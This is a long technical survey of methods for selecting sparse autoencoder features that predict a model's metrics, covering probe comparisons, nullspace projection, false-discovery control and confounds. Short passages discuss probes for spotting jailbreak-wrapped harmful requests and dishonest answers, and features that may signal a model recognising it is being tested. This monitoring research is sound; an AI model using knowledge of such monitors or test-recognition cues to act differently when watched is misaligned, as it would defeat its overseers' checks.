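EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, prompts a language model to describe a feature in four steps, using texts that activate the feature and its activation strength on each token. The model lists up to five interesting tokens, describes what the texts share, lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, and then writes an explanation. The likelier tokens come from multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the output matrix of the model being studied, so they show the feature's direct effect on that model's output.

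Either kind of evidence can show that a feature with a large gap is uninteresting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared feature activations in Gemma 3 1B on prompts from tests and prompts from ordinary use. Most of the features with the largest mean differences represented formatting, such as digits, capital letters or fragments of other scripts. One exception had top tokens meaning "statement" in English, Hindi and Spanish, which fits the way benchmark questions present claims. From the ranking alone, an analyst could have taken all of these features for signs that the model recognizes a test.

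A feature's top-activating examples aren't enough to interpret it, because the feature may never reach its highest values on the prompts used to fit the probe. Suppose it reaches 40 on a large collection of web text but stays between 2 and 5 on the probe's prompts. Its correlation with the metric then comes entirely from activations between 2 and 5, which may have a different meaning from those near 40. The analyst should also read examples from that lower range, taken from the probe's prompts.

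Zhang and Wang tested descriptions over the whole range of a feature's values. They showed a language model three texts on which the feature had low, medium and high values, and asked it to put them in order using only the description. For 80 artificial features, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the medium and high cases. The correct description scored better on the ordering test for all 80 features, but for at most 22 on tests of only whether the feature fires, because both descriptions predict firing on the same texts. On real SAEs, the language model put the three texts in the right order a little over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

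Near misses are texts that nearly fit a proposed description of a feature, or that fit it but don't make the feature fire. They matter most when the analyst selected the feature by comparing two groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature can separate reasoning from other text even if it responds only to particular words. To check a supposed reasoning feature, the analyst could collect arguments without words such as "therefore", and texts that use those words without arguing anything. If the feature fires on the words whether or not there is an argument, the description should name those words.

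The test is much easier when the inactive texts are chosen at random. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) checks a description on eight new texts that activate the feature and eight that strongly activate other features chosen at random. For feature B, "well-known people" would probably pass, since few random texts would be about well-known people who aren't scientists. Texts about famous athletes would show that the description is too broad, and they are easy to find because feature A fires on them and B doesn't.

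The way of combining the scores also matters. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive texts and calculates

score = 2 r⁺ r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

where r⁺ is the share of active texts that match the description and r⁻ is the share of inactive ones that don't. A vague description that matches all four active texts but also three of the inactive ones gets 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. A plain average would give it 0.63. A description that matches everything gets zero.

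Feature descriptions need stricter checks in later rounds, because a larger share of the features the probe selects will be noise. With 1,000 prompts, the best of 16,000 unrelated features would typically correlate with the metric at about 0.13 by chance. That figure barely changes from round to round, while the remaining genuine correlations get weaker as the best features are zeroed. Later features also tend to resemble earlier ones, and an annotator who has just labelled ten features "famous people" may see the same theme in the eleventh.

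Reasonable precautions for later rounds are to test each feature by itself on validation data, to take near misses from texts that activate the features already removed, and to mix in random features without telling the annotator which they are. If the explanations for the random features are just as convincing as the others, the annotations from that round have little value.

### Removing directions instead of features

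An older procedure runs a similar loop on activations. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, describe iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. The analyst fits a linear probe to the full activation and removes everything that lies along its direction. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, each activation h becomes

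h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

The analyst fits a new probe to h′, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats these steps until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Projection deletes whatever any feature adds along ŵ, while zeroing a column deletes only one feature, even if others have nearly the same decoder direction. Projection can also take at most as many steps as the activation has coordinates, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small, while an SAE's table may have 16,000 columns. The directions that projection removes have no labels, whereas each column in the zero-and-refit loop has texts that the analyst can read.

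*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that one round is rarely enough. Researchers often remove a probe's direction while the model runs and take the drop in accuracy as a measure of how much the model needed the information. Jiang fitted a new probe to the altered activations to check whether the information was gone. The experiments used five kinds of small network trained on three tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets nest or whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. After one direction was removed, the refitted probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks. On the bracket task, a Transformer's probe had an accuracy of 1.000 both before the removal and after refitting. On the odd-or-even task, the figures for Mamba, another kind of network, were 0.987 and 0.988.

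Suppose an activation contains the answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Zeroing that copy leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a refitted probe can predict y perfectly from the second copy. In the small example, A and B also carry overlapping information, but B recovers only part of what A predicted.

Real activations held many more than two copies. On the bracket task, Jiang removed 100 of 128 directions, and a new probe still had an accuracy of 0.31 to 0.45, where chance was about 0.09. In pretrained models with 768 coordinates, only 4 of 16 runs fell to chance within 256 removed directions. These are dense directions, not SAE features, so we can't use these numbers to predict how many rounds a table of features would need. Given these results, though, it wouldn't be surprising if the loop's validation score fell slowly.

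Removing the whole set of directions also changed the conclusion about how much the networks used the information. It lowered their above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine out of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by at most 3.9%. On two of the tasks, removing only one direction had lowered it by at most 4.9%, which looked like evidence that the networks hardly used the information. The exception was a Mamba network that did the task as well as before after 23 directions were removed, even though no linear probe could then beat chance by more than about a point.

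Rozanova and colleagues had found more cases like that exception. They used language models trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, on examples designed so that the answer depended on exactly two properties. Removing either property's directions usually barely changed accuracy. Removing the directions for the correct answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points in one of their two most accurate models, but by 16.5 in the other. They suspect that the procedure removed too few directions from such high-dimensional activations to affect the model. Jiang points out that information can also survive in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe can't detect.

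When the zero-and-refit loop stops, sparse linear probes can no longer predict the metric from the remaining columns, but a nonlinear model might. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct might also predict the metric.

### Zeroing a column and ablating a feature

Several operations go by the name of "removing a feature", and they change different things.

| Operation | What changes | What stays the same |
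|---|---|---|
| Set column j to zero | the input to the next probe | the other columns and the metric |
| Subtract z_j d_j from recorded activations | the difference-in-means direction | the table of features and the metric |
| Project a direction out of recorded activations | everything along that direction | the metric |
| Subtract z_j d_j while the model runs | later computation, and possibly the metric | activations at earlier layers |

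The first three use data from a model that has already finished running, so the model's answers and their accuracy stay as they were. Only the fourth is an ablation. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes a standard precaution for it. Replacing x with the edited reconstruction would also remove the SAE's error, x − x̂. Adding that error back gives

(x̂ − z_j d_j) + (x − x̂) = x − z_j d_j

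and the activation then differs from the original only by the feature's contribution.

Some tests zero features without refitting. One SAEBench test, as Chanin describes it, fits a probe for each of several classes, zeroes the features that matter most to one probe, and measures how far that probe's accuracy falls compared with the others. A large, selective drop shows that the existing probe relied on those features, but other features may carry the same information.

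Zeroing a feature's column can also have no effect on a probe even when ablating the feature affects the model. Guo and colleagues compared these two effects for probes that read only the last token. In many cases, the probe implied little or no change where ablation had a noticeable effect. In almost all of these cases, the feature fired earlier in the prompt but not on the last token, so its column was already zero. Later layers could still pass its contribution on to the answer.

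## How well the selected features predict compared with full activations

Researchers usually compare a short list of features with a dense probe, a linear model fitted to the whole activation. If ten features predict the metric almost as well as the dense probe, they capture most of what a linear model can learn about the metric at that layer. If they do much worse, an analyst who reads only the list is missing information that helps predict the metric. The dense probe predicts better in most published comparisons, though the size of the gap varies a lot with the task and the number of features.

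### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test, using 113 datasets in which every prompt has a yes/no label, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each prompt in layer 20, where the dense methods did best. They then trained classifiers on up to 1,024 prompts per task.

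For the SAE probes, they ranked features by the absolute size of the raw mean gap, kept the top 16 or the top 128, and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression. In a trial run, the AUC had risen with the number of features on almost every task, usually smoothly. They chose 16 to make the probes easy to interpret and 128 for performance. Dictionary size hardly mattered, but SAEs with more active features per token made better probes.

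The researchers compared SAE probes with five methods that use the full activation: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. In a test they called the "quiver of arrows", they measured how much an analyst who already had these five methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, once with the five methods alone and once with the SAE probes added. Adding the probes can lower the result. For example, if the best of the five scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the analyst would pick the SAE probe and the test AUC would fall by 0.02.

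This procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The drop may have occurred because entering several SAE probes per task gives them more chances of a lucky validation score. But the best SAE probe also did worse on average than the best of the other methods in a direct comparison. SAE probes had no overall advantage in a repeat on Llama 3.1 8B either, although they did clearly better on a few tasks.

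These probes read only the last token, so the researchers also tried taking each feature's maximum over the prompt. SAE probes had beaten the last-token baselines on 2.2% of tasks, and with pooling they won on 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baselines a way to combine tokens too, an attention probe with the score

Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), with weights a_t proportional to e^(q · x_t)

where x_t is the activation at token t, q determines which tokens count, and v is the probe's direction. Once each side could choose between pooled and last-token probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper describes this experiment as covering 60 tasks, but its table of results lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five tasks.

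Newer SAEs don't seem to have changed the result much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In October 2026, *Shaped SAEs* tested a new design on the 113 tasks and found only a marginal improvement, although the design had beaten existing SAEs on SAEBench. It had also beaten raw activations on SAEBench, but the probe there could use only a few coordinates of the raw activation, which makes it a much weaker baseline than a dense probe.

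### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

A probe restricted to 16 meaningful features might do better than a dense probe when the training data are poor, because a dense probe has thousands of weights and can easily fit noise. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by varying the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50%.

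SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any setting. The procedure selected them more often, on up to 40 tasks, but with very few examples this was mostly because several methods tied with perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. Flipped labels also corrupt the validation data, so for that test the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe that used 128 features. The SAE probe did better in many individual cases but not on average.

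For eight tasks, the researchers also changed the test prompts by translating some into other languages, altering the spelling of names, or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression.

One task asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". The best feature was described as firing on mentions of living rooms in houses or apartments, without mentioning language, but its AUC was 0.99 on English test sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French.

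They also tested whether irrelevant features caused SAE probes to generalize badly on three tasks. For each task, they took the eight features with the largest mean gaps, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance to the task, taking into account the planned change in the test data. They then removed features, starting with the lowest-ranked. Going from eight features to one raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment.

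Pruning failed on the third task, recognizing politicians. The paper's main text reports an increase of 0.077, but this is almost certainly a decrease, because the main text also concludes that the task needs all eight features and the appendix lists the task as a failure.

Even the successful cases recovered little of the loss, since the best "living room" feature alone had fallen by about 0.35. Irrelevant features were therefore probably not the main problem. The descriptions were also an unreliable guide. The language model ranked a feature for laboratory equipment last for the "living room" task, but that feature had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.648.

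### Finding faults in datasets

Features can be useful even when they don't improve predictions, because reading them may show what a probe has learned. CoLA is a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and that alone had an AUC of 0.76. When it fired on a sentence labelled grammatical, the label was often wrong, as with "He will can go". The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

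On those disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote most often, followed by a 128-feature probe and then logistic regression on the full activation. The probes with more weights had probably learned more of the wrong labels. Across all the sentences, the three were about equally accurate.

In another dataset, one feature separated human-written texts from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so the feature was detecting an artifact of data preparation.

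Logistic regression revealed both faults. Among the sentences labelled grammatical, those it most confidently classified as ungrammatical were mostly mislabelled. When the researchers ran the human-or-ChatGPT probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

The two lead researchers still say in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that SAEs made such faults considerably easier to find, because feature descriptions and example texts were already available online. They also expect the dense method to miss a fault that is only the second or third strongest influence on the probe. This seems right, since a dense probe has a single direction and the texts that score highest on it mostly reflect the strongest influence.

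### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth. The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, even when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. The data also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The training set had 4,046 examples. To test how well each probe generalized, they used another 3,850 examples that came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks.

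A dense probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Using five or more features closed most of the gap on familiar data, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. But on the unfamiliar data, the sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense one. Ranking features by mean gap and selecting them with an L1 penalty gave similar results, so the choice between these methods doesn't explain why the sparse probes did worse.

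The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought a sparse probe would use only the few concepts that matter and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. They also thought their SAEs might lack concepts specific to chat, so they trained the SAEs further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap.

One experiment separated the effect of the SAE from that of feature selection. The researchers fitted a dense probe to the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, with no limit on the number of features. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on x on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. With the further-trained SAE, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered little on familiar data but more on unfamiliar data, and no choice of features could have recovered it.

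Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the meaningful ones.

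The researchers' comparison slightly understates the value of features. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed this because a feature for question marks separated the two groups so well. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which presumably helped the dense probe generalize. They still gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this comparison and negative findings by others, including the AxBench tests of steering.

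### Answerability and a stepwise search

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the text provided. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, SAEs with about 131,000 features, and 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions. On held-out SQuAD questions, the best single features were about 80% accurate, and a dense probe was about 90% accurate.

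Both the selected features and the dense probe had uneven results on other kinds of question. Some features and the dense probe did well on equations with or without an unknown variable. A few features matched the dense probe on another set of short passages. Features did badly on yes/no questions. The dense probe did badly on questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people, but some features did fairly well on them. The dense probe's accuracy on unfamiliar data also varied a lot between random samples of the training data. Its accuracy is therefore not a dependable upper limit for the features when the test data differ from the training data.

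The researchers built groups of features one feature at a time. To form groups of size k, they tried adding each of the 500 best single features to each of the 50 best groups of size k − 1, testing at most 25,000 groups per step. Keeping 50 groups rather than one makes the search less likely to get stuck with a poor early choice. It still misses features that help only in combination, since they won't be among the 500 best single features.

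Larger groups, up to five features, predicted better on SQuAD. On the other datasets, they were no better than the best single feature and sometimes worse. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found features with an accuracy above 0.8 on each. The dictionary contained good predictors for each kind of question, but a search on SQuAD alone had missed them. An analyst who wants features that predict a metric across several kinds of prompt should include those kinds in the search.

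### Very few positive examples

Sometimes one group has very few examples, as when a model has misbehaved three times in thousands of conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam using 1,750 negative examples, and probes to detect dishonest answers using 340. They compared these with probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

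With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negative examples raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was at most 0.007. The benefit didn't clearly carry over when the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails. With few positive examples, the AUC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

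They also had a language model write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Larger amounts of artificial spam made the average probe worse, but SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times the original number.

These averages mix SAE probes with dense ones, so they don't show which kind of probe needs fewer examples. The SAE probes also used 1,024 features, far more than a person would read. The averages do show that an analyst selecting features doesn't need to discard low-value examples to match the size of a smaller high-value group.

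Tyagi and Heimersheim selected features by raw mean gap and acknowledged that this favours features with large values. They cite a finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that scaling the gaps improves probes with fewer than 32 features but makes little difference for larger probes. Most lists short enough to annotate have fewer than 32 features, the range where scaling helps.

### A result in favour of SAE probes

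Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a case in which SAE probes generalized better than probes on full activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran the study with its client Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. Both had an interest in a good result, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because it used private messages from Rakuten's customers.

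The probes had to mark names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, the companies trained them on artificial messages and tested them on real ones, in English and Japanese. Probes on SAE features found more of the personal information in the real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. The activation probes did better only in tests on English alone. A much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE probes and more partial ones.

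Goodfire suggests the result differs from earlier ones because the training and test data differed more, the task was to classify single tokens, and much of the text was Japanese. The SAE was also relatively small, with 32,768 features, which may have reduced feature splitting. The study doesn't isolate the effect of each factor.

The winning probe was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, with access to all the SAE's features. The result is evidence that an SAE's features can be a better input than the activation, at least under a large change in the data, but not that a few selected features would have done as well.

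### Does selection have to lose information?

Peng and colleagues argue that an SAE's output contains less information than the original activation, so a probe on that output is at a disadvantage. Selecting only some of the features loses more information. The values of ten features are a function of the activation, so the best possible predictor using only those features can't beat the best possible predictor using the full activation.

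Probes in practice aren't the best possible predictors, so features can outperform full activations in two ways. First, a sparse probe may overfit less, although researchers looked for this advantage in the tests with scarce data and didn't find it. Second, the encoder is nonlinear, so a linear probe on features can represent relationships that a linear probe on the activation can't. Suppose the metric is high whenever a quantity u is far from zero in either direction. A linear probe on u fails because its output can only increase or only decrease as u increases. If one SAE feature equals max(u − 1, 0) and another equals max(−u − 1, 0), a linear probe with positive weights on both can predict the high values in both directions.

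*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that when a network represents more concepts than it has coordinates, a label that is a weighted sum of the concepts may not be a weighted sum of the coordinates. In its experiments, the training data combined concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test data combined 1 with 3. SAEs and linear probes on the activation both failed on the new combination, so a nonlinear encoder does not guarantee better generalization.

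An experiment on artificial data suggests that current SAEs cause some of the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from known features, so every label corresponds to a feature that is actually in the activations. Dense probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Vague concepts can't explain this difference, though they might explain part of the gap for a property like harmful intent.

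Researchers disagree about what the gap implies about SAEs. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalize better. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which need not be true. Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the 113-task comparison, replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

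Marks would prefer tests in which people decide which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. The pruning experiment was a small test of this kind on three tasks, except that language models made the decisions instead of people. It produced modest gains.

Peng and colleagues accept the loss in predictive performance but argue that it matters little when the aim is to form hypotheses. Suppose a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks. The analyst can label each headline for whether it mentions a protest and compare the clicks, without using the feature again. If the feature fired on only half of the protest headlines, it would be a poor detector, but it would still have suggested the right hypothesis. They cite a study, run by some of the same researchers, in which hypotheses from SAE features were more often statistically significant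 than those from several other methods, including selecting coordinates of the text embeddings directly.

Selecting features seems more useful for learning what correlates with refusals or errors than for predicting them. It produces a list that a person can read and check, so losing a few points of AUC is reasonable when that is the aim. An analyst who only wants to predict refusals or errors should start with a dense probe on the full activations, since it takes less work and usually predicts better.

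### What a low score implies

A small set of features can score low even when every feature in it is related to the metric, because each may fire on few examples. For instance, a feature that fires on 10% of high examples and never on low ones has an AUC of only 0.55. Five such features that fire on different examples together reach an AUC of 0.75, and ten reach 1. In such cases, a larger k would help.

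If the selected features score well below a dense probe on the full activations, they are not a full account of the metric. For example, if the dense probe reaches an AUC of 0.90 and ten features reach 0.70, much of the information that predicts the metric is outside those ten. Two more probes, one on the SAE's reconstruction and one on all its features, help locate the missing information. If the reconstruction probe falls well short of 0.90, the SAE has discarded some of the information. If both probes do well, the information is in features that the analyst didn't select, and another round of the zero-and-refit loop may find them.

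When the dense probe also scores badly, the problem may be the choice of layer or token, or noise in the metric. A commenter on the "Takeaways" post objected that Kantamneni and colleagues had used the same layer for every task. A concept might have a few clear features at another layer, while a dense probe at the chosen layer could still predict it by combining many weakly related directions. One of the researchers agreed in principle but doubted that changing the layer would affect the results much.

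The label may also differ from the model's own version of the concept. One reader of the DeepMind study suggested that a feature might represent something close to harmful intent without matching the datasets' definitions. The feature would then score below a dense probe trained on those definitions, but it might predict the model's behaviour better. The same reader proposed predicting that behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse, instead of human labels of the text. Most of the comparisons above use human labels, so they are weaker evidence about how well features predict metrics such as accuracy or refusal rate.

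A high score also calls for caution, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that single features could predict about as well when parts of the SAE were left at their random starting values.

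## Chance correlations, confounds and unstable selections

A feature can rank highly without tracking the measured property. This can happen in three ways, and no single test detects them all: the feature may correlate with the metric by chance, it may track something else that also affects the metric, or it may appear only in one data sample or one training run of the SAE.

### Chance correlations

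Suppose that none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary is related to the metric. A significance test with a cut-off of p = 0.001 still passes about 16 of them, since 16,384 × 0.001 = 16.4. The best of these can look impressive. If the m features are independent of each other, and each correlation measured on n examples is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1/√n, the largest chance correlation is near

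√(2 ln m / n)

With 16,384 features, the formula gives 0.70 for 40 examples and 0.14 for 1,000. These are slight overestimates, and a more exact calculation for normally distributed data gives about 0.60 and 0.13. An analyst with 40 prompts should still expect some feature to correlate with the metric at about 0.6 by chance.

SAE features don't fit these assumptions well. Near-duplicate features lower the largest chance correlation, because they act like a smaller number of independent features. Rare features can raise it. For example, if a feature fires on only one of 1,000 prompts, and the model's loss on that prompt is 10 standard deviations above average, the feature's correlation with loss is 10/√999, or about 0.32.

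Shuffling the metric values gives a threshold without these assumptions. The analyst assigns the values to the examples at random, scores every feature again, and records the largest absolute score. After 1,000 shuffles, the threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. For 1,000 examples and well-behaved features, it would be a correlation of about 0.15. A real correlation of 0.10 would miss that threshold, but it would pass with 10,000 examples, where the largest chance correlation is about 0.04.

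The shuffle has to preserve any structure that could produce a false result. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trains probes to recognize parts of speech, such as nouns and prepositions. A probe could do this by memorizing words, since "of" is nearly always a preposition. As a control, the paper gives each word a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. A probe that only memorizes words does as well on these labels as on the real ones. Shuffling the labels token by token would not detect memorization, because it would break the link between words and labels.

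### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The shuffling threshold is strict, because it keeps the chance of even one false feature at 5%. An analyst who wants fifty candidates to read may accept a few false ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false features on the list, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level q. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which

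p_(r) ≤ r q / m

and keeps the first r features. With 16,384 features and q = 0.1, a list of fifty requires the fiftieth p-value to be at most 0.0003. The procedure works for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used another method, called knockoffs, that takes correlations between features into account. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features, but a program generates them without using the labels. The analyst fits an L1-penalized probe to the real features and the copies together, and gives feature j the score

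W_j = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its copy|

A feature that adds nothing to the others is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features scoring below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t are false. The procedure uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences, using the small language model Pythia 70M. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar tested only the 512 with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of them, so about 13 could be false.

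That guarantee is weaker than it looks because it requires the copies to follow the same joint distribution as the features, and Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which fits sparse features poorly. A feature can also go unselected because it nearly duplicates another or because its effect is too weak to detect, so the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal doesn't follow.

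Splitting the data is simpler. The analyst picks fifty features on one half and tests only those on the other. If all fifty were unrelated to the metric, an average of 0.05 features would pass a cut-off of p = 0.001, compared with 16 when testing the whole dictionary.

### Selecting features inside each fold

Cross-validation can hide chance correlations if the analyst selects the features first and cross-validates only the probe. Suppose there are 40 examples with random labels, half high and half low, and 16,384 features of pure noise. The ten features that correlate best with the labels across all 40 examples each have a correlation above 0.5. A probe that adds these ten, with signs learned from the training folds, would correctly classify well over 90% of the held-out examples but only about half of new examples.

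The cross-validated score is too high because the held-out examples helped to choose the features. If the analyst ranks the features separately in each fold, using only the 32 training examples, the score falls to about 50%. The same applies to any other choice that uses the labels, such as which layer to read or how to pool the tokens. The analyst can check for this mistake by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, including the selection. The score should then be close to guessing, and a higher score means information is leaking from the held-out examples.

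### Comparison with a random dictionary

A feature can predict a concept on new data even if the SAE learned nothing meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by training SAEs with some parts frozen at random values or kept close to them. One version froze the decoder directions. Another froze the encoder directions, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and the decoder. In a third, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

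The researchers ran SAEBench's sparse-probing test on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. The table gives the accuracy for one SAE design with about 160 active features per token, averaged over three training seeds. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| SAE | Layer 12, k = 1 | Layer 12, k = 5 | Layer 19, k = 1 | Layer 19, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
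| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

Across all the designs, layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons at k = 1, but most of the improvement over guessing doesn't require training the whole SAE. An accuracy of 0.72 from a single feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated a concept.

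The paper attributes the high scores to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. The scores come from test data, so a lucky sample doesn't explain them. The activations contain information about the concept, and some random directions happen to pick it up. Shuffling the labels therefore wouldn't reveal the problem. Detecting it requires running the same selection on a random dictionary and measuring how much better the trained one does.

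A convincing description isn't conclusive either. When the decoder was kept near its random initialization, descriptions predicted where features fire with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

### Confounds

A confound is a variable that affects the metric and also correlates with the feature. Common confounds are prompt length, topic, format and token position. Suppose a model answers 80% of short questions correctly but only 40% of long ones, and that a feature fires on 20% of short questions and 60% of long ones, whether or not the answer is right.

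| Questions | Right answers | Feature fires | Wrong answers | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Long | 40 | 24 (60%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| All | 120 | 40 (33%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Over all 200 questions, the feature fires on half of the wrong answers and a third of the right ones, so it seems to predict errors. Collecting more questions of the same kind would only make this difference more statistically significant. There are three common ways to remove the effect of length.

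Stratifying means comparing right and wrong answers separately within each length. The difference is zero for short questions and zero for long ones.

Matching means selecting examples so that both groups have the same mix of lengths. Here the analyst could keep 20 right and 20 wrong answers to short questions, and 40 of each to long ones. The feature then fires on about 28 of the 60 answers in each group. Matching makes the groups easy to read side by side, but it discards 80 of the 200 questions.

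Regressing out length means predicting both the feature and the metric from length, subtracting the predictions, and correlating the residuals. In this example, the correlation goes from −0.17 to zero. This method keeps all the data and can handle several confounds at once, but it removes only the kind of relationship the regression can fit. If accuracy drops sharply beyond 500 words, a linear fit will remove only part of length's effect, so it may be better to divide length into bands.

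Stratifying also improves the shuffled-label test. If the analyst shuffles labels only among questions of similar length, the shuffled data keep the relationship between length and accuracy, so a feature passes only if its correlation with accuracy is stronger than length alone can produce. Another useful baseline is a probe that uses only the suspected confounds. If length and topic predict errors with an AUC of 0.75, and adding ten features raises it to 0.76, the features add little to the prediction.

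Controlling for too much can hide a real effect. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied a model that compares decimal numbers. It sorted the relevant SAE features into ten for the numbers and ten for the prompt's format, and attributed wrong answers under certain formats to the format features. If this is right, format helps explain the errors, and an analyst who regressed it out would miss the features that matter. Controlling for format makes sense if the analyst wants to know which features go with errors among prompts in the same format, but not if the analyst wants to know which go with errors in general.

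Some confounds, especially in wording, are hard to list in advance. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* ranked features by the scaled difference in their mean activation between reasoning and ordinary text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. A few of each feature's strongest tokens were then inserted into ordinary text, for example as three single tokens or one three-token phrase. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, so a few words were enough to activate them without any reasoning.

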